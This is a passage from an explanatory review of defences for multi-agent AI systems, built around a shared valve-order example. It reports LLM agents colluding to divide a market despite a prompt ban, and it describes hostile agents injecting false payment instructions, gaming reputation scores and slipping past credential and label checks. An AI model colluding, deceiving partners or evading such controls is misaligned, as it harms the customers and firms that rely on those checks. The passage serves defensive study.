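An attacker could get around this filter by putting the account number in a shared file instead of a message. Yang and colleagues stress that blocking one step doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same harm. They also found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention, so the last question often has no tested answer.

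### One purchase, three credentials

Some defences give each agent a signed credential that limits what it may do. In the design of *SentinelAgent* (2026), a credential names its sender, its receiver, the permitted actions, the purpose and an expiry time. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous credential, so nobody can replace one link in the chain unnoticed. The valve order might use such credentials as follows:

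1. The buyer's employee signs a credential that lets the procurement agent spend up to £20,000 on 400 valves and their delivery, until Friday evening.
2. The procurement agent signs a narrower one for the inventory agent: up to £800, only for moving this order.
3. The inventory agent signs one for the scheduling agent: up to £740, only for Thursday's lorry.
4. The scheduling agent presents the chain to the carrier's payment system. Ordinary software checks the signatures, the fingerprints and the expiry times, and confirms that no credential allows more than the one before it.

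This would prevent the £1,500 express booking. The inventory agent could still reword the request as "regardless of cost", but the payment system would read the limit directly, as a signed number.

But the first credential in the chain reveals the £20,000 ceiling that the buyer wanted to hide from the supplier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that one standard format, W3C Verifiable Credentials, lets a holder show some fields and hide others. If the ceiling is hidden, the supplier can't check that £800 falls within it, but it can still verify that the buyer's agent signed for £800, which is probably enough.

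Giving each helper a lower limit doesn't ensure that their combined spending stays within the original £800, so the payment system still has to count all spending against that amount. If several firms accept the credentials, they need a shared count.

The schemes protect against different things. *HDP* (2026) records which human authorised a task and which agents passed it on, but leaves enforcement to others. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) identifies an agent by a fingerprint of its prompt, tools and configuration. If a haulier gave its agent new tools overnight, the agent would no longer match its old credential, whereas a signed Agent Card wouldn't reveal the change. But if the fingerprint covers only the agent's standing instructions, it stays the same when a hostile message arrives during the task.

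Credential theft is easier to prevent. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today mostly receive secrets that give broad access to whoever holds them, like the token that some agents posted in AE Studio's hackathon. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative in which each use requires a fresh signature from a private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping that key in hardware, where the agent cannot read it. An attacker could still persuade the agent to use the key for them.

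### Who keeps the register?

Credentials need somebody to vouch for the signers. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system in which a central service, the Provider, does this:

1. Each owner proves their identity to the Provider and registers their agents.
2. The owner writes a contact policy, which lists who may contact each agent and how many one-time keys they may have.
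3. An agent that wants to make contact asks the Provider, which checks the policy and issues one key.
4. The receiving agent accepts the key and returns a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of messages.
5. The first agent attaches the token to every message. When the token runs out, it has to ask the Provider for another key.

If the supplier allows a haulier ten keys and each token covers ten messages, the haulier can send 100 messages before the supplier has to renew its permission. A smaller quota cuts off a hostile agent sooner but requires contacting the Provider more often. In a test with agents in Asia and Europe and a Provider in the western United States, the protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes. At that rate, renewals would add about 1.7 seconds to a 100-message conversation with a quota of ten, and 16.5 seconds with a quota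 of one.

Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks. The system rejected seven, including an expired token, a token stolen from another agent and an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. In the eighth, a hostile agent had a valid token, and the system accepted its messages until the token expired. The tests show that the protocol rejects invalid credentials, but not whether a receiving agent would obey a hostile message sent with valid ones.

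The contact policy also doesn't restrict whom the supplier's agent may contact, only who may contact it. When the lorry breaks down and the inventory agent approaches a new haulier, only the haulier's policy determines whether they can talk.

To remove a hostile haulier, the supplier changes its policy so that the Provider stops issuing keys to the haulier. Syros and colleagues write that this also invalidates the haulier's current token, but the checks they list for each message cover only the token's holder, expiry and quota. The supplier can fix this itself by having its own agent delete the token.

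They also claim that registration prevents Sybil attacks, because every agent belongs to a verified human. Registration does let a marketplace count owners instead of agents, but only if the identity service can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. Checking that each account has a human behind it doesn't show whether two accounts share an owner.

SAGA's protection depends on the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider as both keeping the register and enforcing the policies. Syros and colleagues assume that it follows the rules and that nobody tampers with its records, although it may watch who contacts whom. SAGA therefore still needs a common authority, though one with limited powers, and the three firms would have to agree on who runs it. The design could support several Providers,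 but nobody has yet worked out how they would cooperate.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BlockA2A*, took a less centralised approach. They combined a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it, with identifiers that agents can use across organisations. *InterSAGE* (2026), their successor design, drops the blockchain so that the system can also run on small devices and on networks cut off from the internet. According to *AIP* (2026), a decentralised identifier proves that someone controls it, but others still need an outside reason to trust the controller, which tends to bring central authorities back.

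### A hostile agent with valid papers

Suppose the false haulier has registered under its real owner's name, holds a valid credential for £740 and presents it correctly. It can still:

- charge £740 for a lorry that costs £500
- take the money and deliver nothing
- send the inventory agent a false report or a self-copying instruction
- tell a rival buyer when the valves will arrive.

None of this breaks a rule that the payment system can check. A signature shows that somebody's key was used to approve an action. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, proving that a person understood and intended the specific result is an unsolved problem, and more cryptography can't solve it. The paper suggests having a person approve important actions, or proving mathematically that an action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof would be hard to produce for an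 instruction such as "get the valves here by Friday".

Credentials therefore do well on the first of the five questions for impersonation and overspending, but badly for deception. They are also weak on recovery. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), which proposes narrowing credentials like those in the valve order, treats revocation as an open design question. Even instant revocation would not recover the stolen £740 or remove the false report from the supplier's notes.

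### Earning trust in order to spend it

A marketplace could also judge hauliers by their behaviour. Ko and colleagues propose a trust ledger that scores each agent on its errors, its rule violations and the consistency of its messages. Agents with low scores go into quarantine, while those with high scores get priority or even temporary leadership.

This rewards an attacker who is patient. Suppose a marketplace updates a haulier's score $T$ after each delivery by

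$$T_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,T + 0.1\,r,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a good delivery and 0 for a bad one. Newcomers start at 0.5, and hauliers need 0.7 to receive large orders. After 20 honest deliveries of small parcels, the false haulier has a score of 0.94. It then steals an £800 order and drops to 0.85, steals another and drops to 0.76, and steals a third before it falls to 0.68 and loses access. If it registers again under a new name, five honest deliveries will bring it back above 0.7.

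The marketplace could set a haulier's score to zero after a single theft, which would limit the loss to one order, but a rival could ruin an honest haulier with one false accusation. Weighting deliveries by value might work better, because an attacker would have to complete a lot of real business before it could steal much. Starting newcomers near zero would discourage attackers from rejoining under new names, though honest newcomers would also struggle to find work.

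Ko and colleagues propose letting agents exchange signed snapshots of their scores, so that a newcomer could bring a reputation from elsewhere. A signature shows who gave a score but not whether it was deserved, so one person with several accounts could still use each to give the others good scores.

Other defences change who can influence whom, for example by removing links between agents or giving less weight to unreliable ones. Yang and colleagues warn that these methods depend on assumptions about identity, membership and how many members are hostile. The methods may also reduce future influence without removing false evidence that a group has already accepted. When several firms are involved, each can cut only its own links. The buyer can refuse messages from the haulier but can't stop the supplier's agent from passing on what the haulier said.

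### Labels that follow the data

Credentials and scores apply to agents, but a trusted agent may pass on text from an untrusted source. Information-flow control attaches a label to the data and restricts what later steps may do with it. In the case of the false release fee, it might work like this:

1. The tracking agent reads the public delivery page. Software around the agent labels the text "outsiders can edit".
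2. The agent writes a report. The software gives the report the same label, however the agent words it.
3. The inventory agent's software copies the label to its request for £750.
4. The buyer's payment system has a rule that text with this label can't supply a payee or an amount, so it refuses.

Labels don't depend on the model noticing the deception, but they spread quickly. If the tracking agent reads 20 sources and outsiders can edit one of them, everything it writes afterwards carries that source's label, including a correct delivery date. Employees who have to approve every such message will probably start approving them without reading them. Labelling each claim separately would help, but software can't always tell which source a sentence came from.

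This kind of control also works only on routes that the software covers. Yang and colleagues give the example of Maris, which checks messages and tool calls against declared rules and relies on all relevant traffic passing through its checkpoints. Rewording, hidden signals and side effects outside those checkpoints are harder to control. Labelling single answers also doesn't prevent someone from combining several answers to work out protected information.

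In step 3, the buyer relies on the supplier's software to keep the label, but a dishonest supplier could remove it. The buyer can avoid this by treating every message from outside as untrusted. No message from a partner could then add a payee, and an employee would have to add each new carrier to a list. This would slow the response somewhat when a lorry breaks down, but the buyer would not have to trust anyone else's software.

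Labels are also more useful for recovery than credentials or scores. If the supplier discovers that the delivery page was false, it can search its records for everything that inherited the page's label, then delete or recheck what it finds. Yang and colleagues argue that recovery depends on finding these copies and derived notes, revoking the authority that came with them and checking that the repair worked. The supplier can search only its own records, so the buyer would have to run a separate search.

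Ko and colleagues suggest that agents could mark their text with a hidden watermark, for example by slightly favouring certain words, so that a decoder could later identify which agent wrote which text. They acknowledge that the watermark would have to survive rewording and deliberate removal. A hostile agent could also leave it out.

### Rules with fines attached

Some harms can't be traced to one bad message or one hostile agent. Two suppliers can divide a market by watching each other, for example, even when every message is harmless and every credential is valid. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforced rules could prevent this.

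The researchers simulated a market in which two firms each decided how much of two products to make. The price of each product fell as total output rose. They based the market on the 2024 market-division experiment by Lin and colleagues.

Firms in Lin's experiment could earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output, and each firm could make one product at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50. If the firms compete in both products, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800 per round, about 356 more.

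Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **No governance.** The firms tried to maximise profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also contained a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division.
- **Enforced rules.** A program watched the firms' public output for signs of collusion. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (with a minimum of $200), and finally a temporary suspension. Each round, the firms received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

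The researchers call the third regime a governance graph, because a public file sets out every status a firm can have and every permitted step between them. Firms can also return to good standing. A sanction deters collusion if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance of punishment, $S$ is its cost and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding. With Lin's figures, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs 630. It would outweigh the gain of 356 if the program caught at least 56% of collusive rounds.

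The researchers tested six pairs of models, made by matching GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other. Each pair ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
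|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average grade in all six configurations. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini sellers did respond to an instruction against collusion. Those sellers set prices rather than quantities, so the effect of such an instruction may depend on the market as well as the model.

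The result is good evidence that a ban in the prompt isn't enough and that these agents change their behaviour when sanctions follow. It's weaker evidence that customers were better off, because the researchers measured success by specialisation and dominance, the same two things the program punished. Two firms that cut their output of both products equally would raise prices and still get a grade of 0. The program might catch this, since it also looked for synchronised changes and unusually similar output. Profits fell by 16%, though the fines may account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms could learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

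The comparison also doesn't show that the fines caused the difference. Firms under the enforced rules received new, specific feedback every round, while the written ban never changed. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback. Enforcement was frequent, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. The study had no firms known to be competing honestly, so its results don't show how often the program would punish innocent ones.

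The program used only public output and never read the firms' messages or private notes, which is its most useful feature when agents have different owners. A marketplace could run something similar without asking anyone to share a log. But somebody has to run the marketplace, collect the fines and keep suspended firms out. Nobody does this when suppliers send private quotations to each customer, so a suspended firm could switch to selling that way. A fine also doesn't refund the customers who paid too much before the program acted.

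### What protection costs

Defences can also block useful work. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues call this a "security tax" in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), which concerns the trade-off between a group's security and its ability to collaborate. An agent that has learned to distrust unusual requests may refuse a genuine one, such as a change of carrier on Thursday morning. In Zhu's test of saved messages, blocking the coordinator's message also stopped many legitimate tasks.

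Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 transport requests are fraudulent and each would cost £800. A filter that stops four of them saves £3,200, but it also delays 3% of the honest requests at £150 each, which costs about £4,500. The firms would do better without the filter. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were fraudulent and the filter stopped eight, it would save £6,400, which is more than the delays would cost.

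When a system has several owners, a defence may also save one firm money while costing another. If the buyer bears the losses from fraud but the supplier pays for the delays the filter causes, the supplier has a reason to switch the filter off, even when it saves the buyer more than it costs the supplier.

### Untested proposals

Ko and colleagues offer one countermeasure for each of their seven challenges and call them "possible directions". Their paper tests none of them. Besides the trust ledger and the watermark, they propose:

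| Challenge | Proposal | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Train honest agents against agents that invent ways to collude | Owners willing to train agents together or share examples |
| Conflicting goals | A supervising model at each firm negotiates with the other firm's, and people on both sides can approve the result | Staff available whenever agents disagree |
| Self-tuning | A shared critic adjusts each agent's reward to suit the group's goal | A view of every agent's contribution, and agreement on the goal |
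| Context bypass | A model at each firm checks whole conversations against the firm's rules | Rules strict enough to allow for what outsiders might learn elsewhere |
| Confidentiality and integrity | An agent sends an encrypted answer with a short proof that others can check | Faster protocols |

The shared critic would need much the same overview that the firms lack. Ko and colleagues say that the arbitration system behind some of their proposals differs from a hierarchical authority, but the firms would still have to agree on who runs it and what it may access. Checking whole conversations looks like the easiest defence to adopt, because each firm can do it alone.

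### Who answers for the damage

Technical standards leave much of the responsibility unassigned. Version 1.0 of A2A, the protocol agents use to find and contact each other, lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. The request goes back up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification deliberately doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the supplier approves "express transport", the carrier might take that as permission for one lorry or for every lorry that week.

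Two proposals from 2026 would fill part of this gap. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) develops Agentic JWT into a specification for tying an agent's actions to its user's intent. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) would require organisations to explicitly authorise contact between their agents. It would also require a verifiable record whenever an agent creates a helper, so the carrier could tell whose helper was spending the £800. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which are not binding. Goswami's expires on 29 December 2026 and Trujillo's on 1 March 2027. The credentials in *SentinelAgent* instead refer to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards institute. Those controls can specify what an agent must do, but listing them in a credential doesn't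 determine who pays when the agent fails.

Suppose the false haulier takes £740 and disappears, and every signature is valid. The buyer's signature shows that it authorised up to £800 for transport, and the supplier's shows that it chose the haulier. The firms still need a contract to decide who bears the loss. If the contract makes whoever picks a subcontractor liable for that subcontractor's fraud, the supplier has a reason to vet hauliers carefully and keep its filter switched on.

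The contract could also make the firms' logs more reliable without pooling them. Each firm could deposit a fingerprint of every log entry in a shared record, such as the ledger in BlockA2A, and keep the entry itself private. In a dispute, the supplier would hand over the entries for that order, and the buyer could check them against the fingerprints. This would expose any later change, but not an entry that was false from the start. The contract would have to oblige the supplier to keep and produce the originals, because nobody can reconstruct them from the fingerprints.
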